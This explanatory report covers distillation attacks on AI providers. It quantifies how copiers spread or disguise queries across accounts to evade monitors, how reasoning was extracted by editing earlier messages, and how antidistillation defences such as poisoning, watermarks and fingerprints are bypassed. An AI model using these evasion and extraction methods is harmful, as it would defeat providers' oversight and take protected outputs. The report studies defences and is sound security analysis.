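A monitor that checks each account separately collects little evidence on a copier who spreads queries over many accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. At that rate, PRADA would need more than two weeks to collect enough queries to test an account, and a 1,500-query window would take about nine months to fill.

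Copying spread over many accounts would be hard to detect even for a monitor that accumulates evidence over time, because each query adds so little. Suppose each query from a copier differs from normal traffic by a tenth of a standard deviation on some measure. After n queries, the account's average is about 0.1 × √n standard errors from normal. An account with 10,000 such queries is 10 standard errors away, which is unmistakable. If the copier spreads the queries over 1,000 accounts, each sends ten and is only 0.3 standard errors away, well within the range of ordinary customers. A provider that knew which 1,000 accounts belonged together could pool their queries and recover the difference of 10 standard errors.

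### Linking accounts without reading the queries

Providers look for these groups of accounts using payment, network and timing data. If accounts A and B pay with the same card, and B and C connect from the same address, the provider can treat all three as a possible group, even though A and C share nothing directly. Anthropic took the synchronised traffic from DeepSeek's accounts, which also shared payment methods, as a sign that software was spreading one workload across them.

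Links between accounts can mislead, because everyone in an office or university may connect from one IP address. They can also be missing. Anthropic says Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from homes. When Anthropic banned the accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. Its systems can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and they ban accounts that fail the check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that its newer methods have cut the amount of data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%.

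### Finding accounts whose topics move together

If a copier leaves no usable links between accounts, the provider can still examine the queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how much they reveal. Khilar, an independent researcher, had no access to a provider's records and used WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The log identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, so the study treats each address as an account, which merges people who share one. The conversations also come from a chat website, while copiers mostly use the programming interface.

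Khilar planted simulated campaigns in this traffic. In each, 50 accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week between them, with each account sending about as many as an ordinary user. The monitor checks one week at a time:

1. The monitor converts every query into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a fingerprint of its topics.
2. The monitor compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks. The difference shows which topics the account asks about unusually often.
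3. It compares the accounts with one another and picks out the group whose differences are most alike.
4. It scores the group. The score is high if the queries concentrate on a broad topic without consisting mainly of near-copies.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is above 99% of the scores from past weeks.

The third step has two main versions, and the choice between them matters when a campaign mixes its useful queries with ordinary ones. Suppose a typical account asks one maths question in every 40 queries. A campaign account whose 40 queries are all maths questions has 39 more than expected. If half its queries are ordinary, the excess falls to about 20. A student who asks 40 chemistry questions then stands out more than any account in the campaign, and a monitor that gives more weight to larger differences may pick the student.

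Khilar's better version compares only the direction of each difference and ignores its size. Fifty accounts that all lean even slightly towards maths still form a group, while the student has nobody to be grouped with. This version also removes any shift in topic that all accounts share that week.

### The most coordinated ordinary users

Ordinary users can also look coordinated. Hundreds of students can ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send similar requests from several accounts. The monitor always finds some group that looks more coordinated than the rest, so it can detect a campaign only if the campaign looks more coordinated than any group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

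The barrier limits any monitor that reads only queries. Suppose an honest group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, then

chance of detecting the campaign in a given week ≤ α / π.

If such a group appears in ten of 100 weeks without a campaign, a provider that accepts one false alarm in those 100 weeks can let the monitor raise an alarm in only one of the ten. A week with a campaign looks the same as those ten, so the monitor will detect the campaign at most 10% of the time.

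If the campaign differs from every honest group, even slightly, the provider can add up evidence over time. The best possible test needs an average of about

ln(1/α) / D weeks,

where D measures how much evidence one week provides. With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6. If D is 0.5, the test needs about nine weeks, and if the copier imitates users well enough to halve D, it needs about 18. Imitation of this kind delays detection without preventing it, though a copier may have what it needs by then.

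### Seventeen weeks of new traffic

Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of traffic, so good results on those weeks could partly reflect choices that happened to suit them. For the main test, Khilar therefore fixed the code in advance and ran it once on 17 later weeks. The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm. The last version also compares directions, but it scores up to 20 groups each week and keeps the highest score.

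| What the week contained | Compares directions | Gives weight to size | Scores many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Maths questions from a public dataset | 100% | 86% | 97% |
| The same, half mixed with real users' prompts | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Only real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| An honest maths test run from ten accounts | 100% | 87% | 97% |
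| An honest maths test run from three accounts | 34% | 88% | 93% |

All three versions detected the simple campaigns in at least 86% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%, twice the intended rate. Monitors that checked accounts separately had caught almost none of these campaigns on the development weeks. The maximum mean discrepancy detector from the previous section did better than those monitors, but it raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases when Khilar set its limit from earlier weeks.

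Only the version that compares directions still detected campaigns mixed with ordinary prompts. Its detection rate was between 50% and 57% when Khilar repeated the test with different queries, 89% with another embedding network and 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's accounts together. None of the three versions could usefully detect the campaign built from real users' prompts, since even a 4% detection rate is barely higher than the false alarm rate.

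The last two rows show a serious weakness: a customer who runs a standard maths test from ten accounts triggers the monitor as often as a copier does. On the development weeks, the monitor caught campaigns made of human-written questions even more often than machine-generated ones, although Khilar had expected it to recognise the machine-generated ones. The monitor detects groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever their reason, so somebody has to review each alarm before the provider bans anyone.

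Khilar recorded 184 predictions before running the experiments. Of these, 74 failed and another 30 held only in part. Publishing the failures makes the successes more believable, although no outside body recorded when Khilar made the predictions. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 17 weeks, and the false alarms all fell in two or three of those weeks.

### Fifty-one extra questions

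The campaign that the monitor missed was designed by calculating the best way to hide. The copier sends prompts taken from real users, but with a higher share of useful ones. In the WildChat data, 1.48% of ordinary queries concerned the kind of maths that the simulated copier wanted. At 1,640 queries a week for 12 weeks, the campaign sends n = 19,680 queries. If it behaved exactly like ordinary users, about 291 of them would be useful (19,680 × 0.0148).

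The number of useful queries in ordinary traffic varies by chance, and a small excess can hide within that variation. If p is the ordinary share of useful queries, the largest excess that stays hidden is about

√(2 · p · (1 − p) · n · ln(1/α)).

With p = 0.0148 and α = 1%, this is √(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605), or about 51. The copier gets around 342 useful answers from 19,680 queries. A campaign four times as large could add only twice as many, about 103, to an expected 1,165, because the number added grows with the square root of the number of queries.

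This limit assumes an ideal monitor that is already watching the right accounts. Real monitors perform far worse. In the campaign that escaped Khilar's monitor, half the prompts were about maths, or roughly 820 a week, where ordinary users would have sent 24. By the same theory, an ideal monitor watching the right accounts would need only three or four queries on average to detect so large a difference, so most of the difficulty is in finding those accounts.

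Khilar also calculated a limit for a monitor that can tell which accounts ask mainly about maths but not which of them belong to a copier. About 0.25% of accounts are of this type, so a service with 100,000 accounts would have about 250 of them in a week. A copier could add about 14 more over 12 weeks before an ideal test would detect the increase. No monitor in the study achieved this limit.

### What hiding cost the copier

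An undetected campaign matters less if the copier learns little from it. Khilar trained a small student model with 360 million parameters on 3,000 questions and answers from each type of campaign, then tested it on 400 school-level maths problems. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of them.

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Maths questions from a public dataset | 10.4 |
| The same, half mixed with real users' prompts | 7.6 |
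| Maths questions rewritten to resemble users' messages | 4.4 |
| Only real users' prompts, half of them about maths | 2.2 |

The last two campaigns escaped every version of the monitor. The better of them kept 42% of the gain from the simple campaign (4.4 out of 10.4), so the copier lost at least 58% of the benefit by hiding. The mixed campaign lost less, because its ordinary prompts only used up queries that could have gone to maths.

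These results might not apply to a large company's campaign. Khilar trained each student only twice, using answers from existing datasets and logs instead of a live model. A gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 problems. A fairly weak model did the rewriting, and a stronger one might produce more convincing messages.

The effect of hiding on a student's gains also depends on what the student can already do. A different student, with 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths questions and no more from 900. It could apparently do the maths already and only had to learn the expected form of the answers. Mixing in ordinary prompts did not reduce its gain. A company that wants to bring out a skill its model already has could therefore run a small campaign and lose little by hiding it.

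### When copiers are a tiny share of users

The 50 planted accounts made up more than a tenth of all accounts in each of the 17 weeks. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. To test larger populations, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks and kept the campaign at 50 accounts. The table shows the results for the version of the monitor that gives weight to size.

| Campaign's share of accounts | Campaigns detected |
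|---|---|
| 20% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 42% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0% |

Even these figures are generous, because Khilar set the alarm limit using the harmless traffic in the test, which a provider couldn't do. With limits set in advance, no version had both a low false alarm rate and useful detection when the campaign's share was 2.5% or less. The campaign's accounts, scored as a group, still exceeded the limit at every size, but the monitor was picking other groups.

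Scoring many groups helped with this. It found at least 93% of the simple campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but again only with limits set from the test traffic. With realistic limits, its best false alarm rate was about 5%, too high for a service that checks many groups.

The monitor works much better if the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, perhaps from payment records, Khilar could find 96% to 100% of the campaign by looking for accounts whose differences in topic were most similar to those of the known accounts. The test assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for. The result suggests that in a campaign of 50 accounts, 15 known accounts could lead to nearly all of the other 35.

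Contaminated calibration data reduced detection here too. When a campaign had grown gradually during the weeks used to set the limits, the detection rate of the version that compares directions fell from 98% to 32%, and the version that scores many groups detected nothing. An alarm limit at the 99th percentile depends on the highest 1% of past scores, so a copier present in slightly more than 1% of the past record can determine the limit. Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed record for comparison, though in an earlier test this restored only part of the lost detection.

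Relayed customer requests, like those Moonshot allegedly sent, may be impossible to detect from queries alone. If the traffic exactly matches that of honest users, the α / π limit applies. An account that mixes many people's conversations might still look unusual, but Khilar didn't test this.

### Timing as a link between accounts

Software that runs a campaign also has to decide which account sends each request. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls this part of the software the dispatcher and looks for traces of it in the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes, regardless of what the queries contain.

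Suppose eight programs, or workers, share 40 accounts, and each worker waits for an answer before sending its next request. At most eight requests are ever in progress. When one account becomes idle, another soon becomes busy, because the same worker has moved to it. Forty independent customers wouldn't take turns like this. Khilar measures the effect with the ratio

R = Var(N) / Σ Var(Xᵢ),

where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, N is the total for the group, and Var is the variance over time.

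If two accounts alternate perfectly, one of them is always busy and the total N is always 1, so Var(N) and R are both 0. If they are always busy at the same moments, R is 2. Independent accounts give an R of about 1. For eight workers that are each busy 80% of the time and choose among 40 accounts at random, R is about 0.2. Some dispatchers go through their accounts in a fixed order, so accounts next to each other in the list tend to be busy at overlapping times, which is another pattern.

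The method is most useful when another alarm has already identified part of a campaign. Khilar started with 20% of a group's accounts and ranked all others by how well their timing fitted theirs. He tested this on logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models, after adding simulated groups to the real traffic. Within 20 minutes, for four common kinds of dispatcher, a randomly chosen account from the group ranked above a randomly chosen unrelated one 94% to 100% of the time. This held in two separate hours of traffic that Khilar hadn't used to develop the method. According to Anthropic figures that Khilar cites, the company's classifiers often take up to two hours to ban an account, so the ranking could be ready first.

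Even at 94%, a reviewer would still have work to do, because an average of 180 out of 3,000 unrelated accounts would rank above a given account from the group. In an earlier test with about 700 accounts, 72% of the top-ranked accounts belonged to the group for one common dispatcher. The method also picked out a legitimate company's ten accounts, which shared work, just as readily and without error.

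Searching without any known accounts was less successful, and failed to find a simulated group with a fixed order in either of the two new hours. It did find a real group of 46 accounts in the hour used for development. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. If software had chosen among the accounts at random, their totals would typically have differed from the average by about 14. A later search, which Khilar hadn't planned in advance, found a similar group of 56 accounts in one of the new hours. Nobody outside Chutes knows who runs these accounts, and sharing work this way may be legitimate there. If ten honest groups share accounts for every copier that does, only one alarm in 11 involves a copier.

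The method assumes that workers wait for each answer and move between accounts. If each worker keeps to one account, the campaign produces the same timing as a set of independent automated customers, so no timing test can tell them apart. When accounts had strict request limits and the copier could run only a few workers, the campaign could escape detection while running at 55% to 61% of its normal speed at best. With looser limits, escaping detection barely slowed the campaign. The method can also miss relays that pass on independent users' requests. Of the 68 predictions Khilar recorded for this study, 52 held, but Khilar also designed all the simulated campaigns.

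A provider can test a suspected link between accounts by randomly delaying the ends of some answers by a fraction of a second and checking whether other accounts then send their next requests later. Because the provider made the random choices, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce the same result. This method linked accounts when workers sent their next request immediately after each answer, but not when they waited for irregular periods.

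In the October study, Khilar simulated a slower experiment that restricted suspected accounts in randomly chosen weeks to see whether their work moved elsewhere. The experiment caught every campaign that moved work to accounts the monitor hadn't flagged. In 82% to 98% of runs, it also flagged an honest team that shared its work the same way.

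## How can a provider limit copying, or prove it afterwards?

Monitors miss copiers who spread their queries thinly or relay real customers' requests, so providers also try to make their models' answers less useful as training data. If a rival has released a model, a provider may want to prove that the rival trained it on those answers.

### Keeping the reasoning back

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic tightened access to Claude's reasoning. Customers normally see a summary instead of the full text. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to look for distillation attempts, and bans accounts that it links to a campaign. It also blocked the method that it says Moonshot and DeepSeek had used to turn coded reasoning back into readable text.

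Anthropic calls each piece of coded reasoning a "thinking block", and the customer's software sends it back with every later message. By editing the messages that came before the block, a copier could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and write it out. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the new check:

1. The customer's software sends the whole conversation, including the block and a new message.
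2. The interface compares the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages with the ones that produced the block.
3. If they match, Claude reads the block and continues. If they don't, the interface returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the block and lets Claude answer without it.

On four recent models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so a copier can't move saved transcripts to a new account after a ban. The check on edited conversations began with accounts opened on or after 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. It covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but older accounts are still exempt on some other models.

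Anthropic's estimate of a 90% to 99% reduction refers to extracted reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens is now "10 to 100 times lower". A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for three companies together in February. The estimate also depends on Anthropic recognising extraction, so if a copier switched to a method that Anthropic can't detect, the measured amount would fall even though the copying continued. Anthropic acknowledges that no highly sophisticated attempt has yet tested the measures.

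The company puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean many false alarms on a busy service.

Anthropic also measured how much less a student model learns from summaries than from full reasoning. A student trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 repairs is too large to attribute to chance. The student trained on summaries still completed most of the repairs, but how much the summaries contributed depends on what it could do before training.

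### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI's interface drops the reasoning that follows any edited message. A classifier also checks what the model sends to outside tools, because a copier could get the model to put its reasoning into a search query or a file.

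In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But an internal test covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and the July campaign exploited a bug that OpenAI fixed afterwards.

OpenAI also compared student models trained on exact reasoning with student models trained on summaries, using programming and defensive security tasks. The models trained on exact reasoning did better, even after a little reinforcement learning.

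### What honest developers lose

Many legitimate programs edit their earlier messages. An agent that works for hours can accumulate more text than the model can read at once, so its software replaces the older messages with a summary. Other programs insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Any of these edits can now fail Anthropic's check. Anthropic offers its own features for summarising old messages and changing tools, both still in beta, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Developers can instead let the interface drop the reasoning, which avoids the error but can make Claude produce many more tokens.

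Customers also lose a record of why an agent acted as it did. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves its sessions to the user's disk. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (patrick, 2026) reports that the log held only an encrypted string of about 600 characters in place of the reasoning. A company can't use such files to give its clients the audit trail it promised them. O'Shei adds that an agent's reasoning often shows the first sign that it is going wrong, so an operator who can't read it may step in too late.

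A summary may still reveal some of these problems, and even full reasoning isn't always reliable, so an operator has to check the agent's actions either way.

### Answers that teach the wrong thing

A provider can also alter its answers so that they remain useful to users but mislead a student model trained on them. For a classifier, this is called prediction poisoning. For example, a road-sign service that would normally give "stop" a confidence of 0.95 and "speed limit" 0.03 could return 0.60 and 0.38. Software that uses only the top label still works, but a student trained on the confidence values learns that the two signs look alike.

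Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, apply the idea to a language model's reasoning. The provider uses a small model of its own, the proxy, to stand in for the copier's student. For each possible next token v, it estimates Δ(v), which measures how much training on that token would raise the student's loss on a set of problems. It then picks the next token with a probability proportional to

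p(v) · e^(λΔ(v)),

where p(v) is the token's ordinary probability and λ sets the strength of the alteration. If λ is 0, nothing changes.

Training the proxy on every candidate token would take far too long, so the provider instead makes a second copy of the proxy, with its weights shifted slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the problems. If the worse copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would probably push a student in the same direction. One comparison gives an estimate of this effect for every token in the vocabulary.

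Here is an example with three candidate tokens and λ = 0.5:

| Next token | Ordinary probability | Δ | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 60% | −1 | 28% |
| "thus" | 30% | 2 | 64% |
| "hence" | 10% | 0 | 8% |

A rule that makes the model favour "thus" over "so" does the reader no harm, but the same rule can favour a wrong number over a right one, which makes the provider's own model worse too. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) report in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that lowering the student's accuracy on school-level maths problems by about 40% also lowered the provider's by about 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept.

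Other methods change the text after the model has finished generating it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the reasoning and keeps the final answer correct. Simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting made the text much less useful for training, without making the provider's answers worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) corrupts the style of the reasoning. A copier might try to clean up the text before training on it, so the researchers ran it through DIPPER, an old tool that swaps words and reorders sentences across whole paragraphs. The student model's accuracy stayed low, but a copier today could use a much stronger language model to clean up the text.

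Anthropic may already have used a form of poisoning. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code showing that Claude Code silently added made-up tool definitions to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

### Altering answers only for suspects

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Limiting the changes to suspected cases spares most customers the loss of accuracy. The agencies also advise companies to share information about distillation campaigns with one another and to look for usage patterns that suggest distillation, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance.

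Altering the answers sent to suspected copiers makes false positives more harmful. Copiers are rare among a service's customers, so even an accurate detector could flag more honest accounts than copiers' accounts.

A customer who gets subtly altered answers may put faulty code into a product or rely on a wrong calculation, with no reason to suspect the provider. If the provider closed the account instead, the customer would know and could appeal. If Moonshot did pass its customers' requests to Claude, altered answers would also have reached those customers. A provider could reduce the harm by altering only the reasoning and leaving the final answer alone, or by having a person confirm each suspicion first.

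Copiers may also notice such countermeasures. The agencies say that the Chinese companies check for them by testing the quality of the answers they collect. A copier could send the same question from a new account and compare the two answers, or give the model problems with known solutions and look for a drop in accuracy.

### Which copier did the test assume?

Most studies of these defences test them against a copier who sends each prompt once and trains on the answer. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that claiming a defence works means little without specifying how many queries the copier can send, how many different prompts they have, and what the interface lets them do. A copier with more queries than prompts can resend a prompt whenever the answer is wrong. Some interfaces also let customers write the beginning of the model's answer, an option that Anthropic removed starting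 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Libon and colleagues retested antidistillation sampling with the same models and 5,231 maths problems its designers had used. The altered reasoning often contained repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training required no extra queries or knowledge of the defence, and it significantly raised the student model's accuracy. They compare the situation with early defences against adversarial examples, which were also tested against attackers who did not try to adapt. They warn that lawmakers and companies may rely on a defence that was not tested against the copiers they are worried about.

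*The Distillation Game* (2026) likewise recommends testing against students that filter the collected answers or give more weight to the useful ones. Libon and colleagues report that defences did much worse against this kind of student than in ordinary tests. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) found that mild poisoning lost its effect once the student was trained further with reinforcement learning. They also doubt that summaries give lasting protection. Large AI companies routinely use such training, so a defence that fails after it would do little against the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused.

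### A watermark in the student

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. In a well-known design that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary at each step into "green" and "red" tokens. The model gets a small push towards green ones. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculate

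z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. For text without the watermark, z should be close to 0.

A student trained on watermarked answers can pick up a weak preference for the green tokens that the watermark favors. To test for this, the provider has the suspected model write a large amount of text and calculates z. If half the vocabulary is green, a student that picks green tokens 52% of the time gets a z of about 4 over 10,000 tokens. An unrelated model would score that high by chance about once in 32,000 tests. If the provider tests 100 unrelated models and accuses any that score 4 or more, it has about a 0.3% chance of making a false accusation.

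This false accusation rate assumes that the tokens are independent, which isn't true if the model keeps repeating the same phrases. The tester should count each repeated sequence once and also run the test on models that can't have seen the watermark. Ma and colleagues also put a watermark in their rewritten reasoning and report reliable detection with no false alarms, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many clean models they tested.

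Further training on other text can weaken the student's preference, and the provider then needs more text to detect it:

| Green tokens in the student's text | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 52% | 10,000 |
| 51% | 40,000 |
| 50.5% | 160,000 |

Generating 160,000 tokens is cheap, so a moderate loss of the preference isn't a serious obstacle. But if the preference disappears completely, no amount of text will reveal it. Someone copying the model can also paraphrase its answers before training on them, which breaks up the token sequences that this kind of watermark depends on.

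### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses peculiarities that a model already has, so the provider doesn't need to alter any answers. The provider collects questions that its model answers unusually, such as with a particular mistake, and asks the suspected model the same questions. For an image classifier, the questions can be adversarial examples that fool the original and its copies but not independently trained models.

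Suppose a provider has 50 such questions, and unrelated models give the same odd answer to 10% of them on average. A suspected model matches on 20. If the questions are independent, the binomial probability that an unrelated model would match on at least 20 is about one in 40 million.

That figure assumes a 10% match rate. Two developers may have trained on the same public text, including answers from the provider's model that users have posted online. If models trained on such shared text match on 30% of the questions, the chance of at least 20 matches rises to about 8%, and the same evidence would not justify an accusation. The provider therefore needs to compare the suspect with recent models trained on similar data.

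Further training can change individual answers, especially if the copier knows which ones matter. If the number of matches falls from 20 to 10, the chance of an unrelated model matching at least as many rises to about 2.5%, even with the 10% rate. The provider therefore has to keep the questions secret, but an outsider needs to see them to check the accusation. The provider could divide the questions into several sets and reveal one set at a time.

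### Testing for the answers themselves

Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a particular collection of text. Models tend to predict text they trained on more accurately, which gives them a lower loss on it. The provider compares the suspected model's loss on answers sent to the suspected accounts with its loss on similar answers that were never released. A t-test, like the one in Slice Finder, shows whether the difference could be chance. The provider needs the model's probabilities for each token, which it can calculate if the weights are public. Many commercial interfaces now withhold these probabilities to prevent extraction.

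A low loss can have causes other than copying. If the released answers dealt with easier questions, an unrelated model would also have a lower loss on them, and the t-test would give a false positive. To rule this out, the provider can generate two answers to each suspicious query, send one at random, and store the other. An unrelated model will then have a lower loss on the sent answer in about half of the pairs, however easy the questions were.

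The calculation is the same as for the watermark. If the sent answer has the lower loss in 5,200 of 10,000 pairs, z is 4 and the false accusation rate is again about one in 32,000. The coin toss makes the two answers comparable, so the provider needn't assume anything about what other models trained on. The provider can also publish a hash of its choices before the rival's model comes out, so an outside expert can later check that nobody changed them. Generating two answers doubles the computation for those queries.

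Further training can make the student forget the exact wording. If the sent answer has the lower loss in only 50.5% of pairs, the provider needs 160,000 pairs to reach the same level of confidence. These pairs must come from exchanges the copier collected, so a provider that recorded too few can't add more later, whereas it can generate watermark text even after the model's release.

A positive result from a watermark test or dataset inference means that the provider's answers, or text derived from them, reached the student's training data, but it doesn't show who collected them. SenseTime, for instance, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and a developer could unknowingly collect watermarked answers from public websites. The provider would still need account or payment records to show that a company had broken its terms.

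Some distillation leaves no copied text to find. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, for use in reinforcement learning. A student model that learns only from those grades is not trained on any text that Claude wrote, so a text watermark can't carry over to it, and dataset inference has no released answers to test.

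## Do developers use these tools, and are they required to?

The tools covered so far work at different stages of a model's lifecycle, so a company must decide when to run each one and who acts on the result. Security tests for ordinary software already run in the build pipeline. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, hoped that tests for attacks on models would run in the same pipeline, so engineers could fix problems without learning a separate routine.

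### One release, from download to monitoring

Suppose a company sells a service that reads job applications and scores the applicants. It has downloaded a newer language model and plans to train it further on past applications before replacing the old model with it. The table shows one check for each stage, with limits the company might choose.

| Stage | Check | Result that stops the release | Who decides |
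|---|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Verify the model file's signature | The signature doesn't match | The pipeline rejects the file automatically |
| Training | Scan the trained weights for a backdoor | The scanner finds a trigger that works | A security engineer, after repeating the test |
| Test | Score 300 résumés with and without hidden text | The score changes in two or more pairs | The pipeline blocks the release automatically |
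| Deployment | Give the new version to 5% of customers | Errors rise clearly above the old version's | The engineer running the service |
| Monitoring | Look for hidden text in incoming résumés | A new kind of hidden text changes scores | The security team, which can restore the old version |

The signature check and the hidden-text test have clear right answers, so they can block a release without human review. A backdoor scanner sometimes flags a clean model, so a person should confirm its alarms before they block a release.

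In the hidden-text test, each pair of résumés looks identical to a reader, but one résumé also contains a list of skills in white letters on the white page. Both should get the same score, apart from a small tolerance for the model's randomness, so the tester doesn't need to know what score the applicant deserves. With one failure in 300 pairs, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 2%.

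Suppose the new version fails on 21 pairs. An engineer traces the failures to an updated PDF reader, which passes white text to the model instead of discarding it as the old one did. She restores the filter, no pairs fail, and the release continues. A test that gave the model plain text would have missed this fault. The product manager may want to release the service despite failures to meet a deadline, so the company should decide beforehand who can approve an exception, and choose someone who isn't responsible for the deadline.

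### How many companies do this?

Few developers used these tools in 2020. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, most of them large and in fields such as finance, healthcare and security. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models (25 of 28 in the paper's introduction). Five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow already resisted these attacks.

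Recent studies don't show how much this has changed, because they are small and mostly cover people who already work on the problem:

- *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts, including students and academic researchers.
- *Organization Matters* (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Five were university researchers.
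- Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference.

Kakkad and colleagues found that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The security finding is plausible, but the study had 12 participants and ran six statistical tests, and neither result for security would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple testing. None of the three studies shows what share of companies test their models before release.

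How actively the tools are maintained gives some indirect evidence of whether developers use them. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools and counted one as active if anyone had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 were inactive and one was in a read-only archive. They estimate that half of such tools become inactive within about 40 months of their first code.

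A tool's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was maintained. CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars on GitHub but was inactive. TextAttack counted as inactive in January but had a new release in August, so an inactive tool has not necessarily been abandoned. The sample also leaves out language-model scanners such as garak and PyRIT, which are still maintained. Developers' attention may have moved from image classifiers to language models.

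The older tools also don't focus on the attacks that companies said they feared most. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, and ten chose poisoning, six model theft and two adversarial examples. In the 28 tools that Owotogbe and colleagues examined, 89.1% of the supported attacks alter a model's input, and few tools cover poisoning or extraction.

### Who owns the tools?

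Several makers of these tools now belong to larger companies. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which makes the file scanner ModelScan, and Check Point bought Lakera, which makes filters for prompt injection. ModelScan was still available in 2026, when Qin and colleagues compared it with other scanners.

OpenAI's purchase of the company behind Promptfoo raises a different concern, because customers use Promptfoo to test both OpenAI's models and its competitors'. The open-source tool has continued so far. If OpenAI lost interest, the licence would let outsiders carry on with the code, but the record of the 28 tools suggests that outsiders often don't take on this work.

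According to Owotogbe and colleagues, IBM gave the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in 2020. As a result, no single company controls it. It was the busiest of the five active tools.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Companies may have neglected these tools because they rarely see the attacks that the tools imitate. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers mostly use simple tricks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no case caused by adversarial examples.

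They also obtained data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

Attackers also have to get past a whole system, not only its model, and many can't see the model at all. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on sending many queries. The detector's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message helped.

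Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

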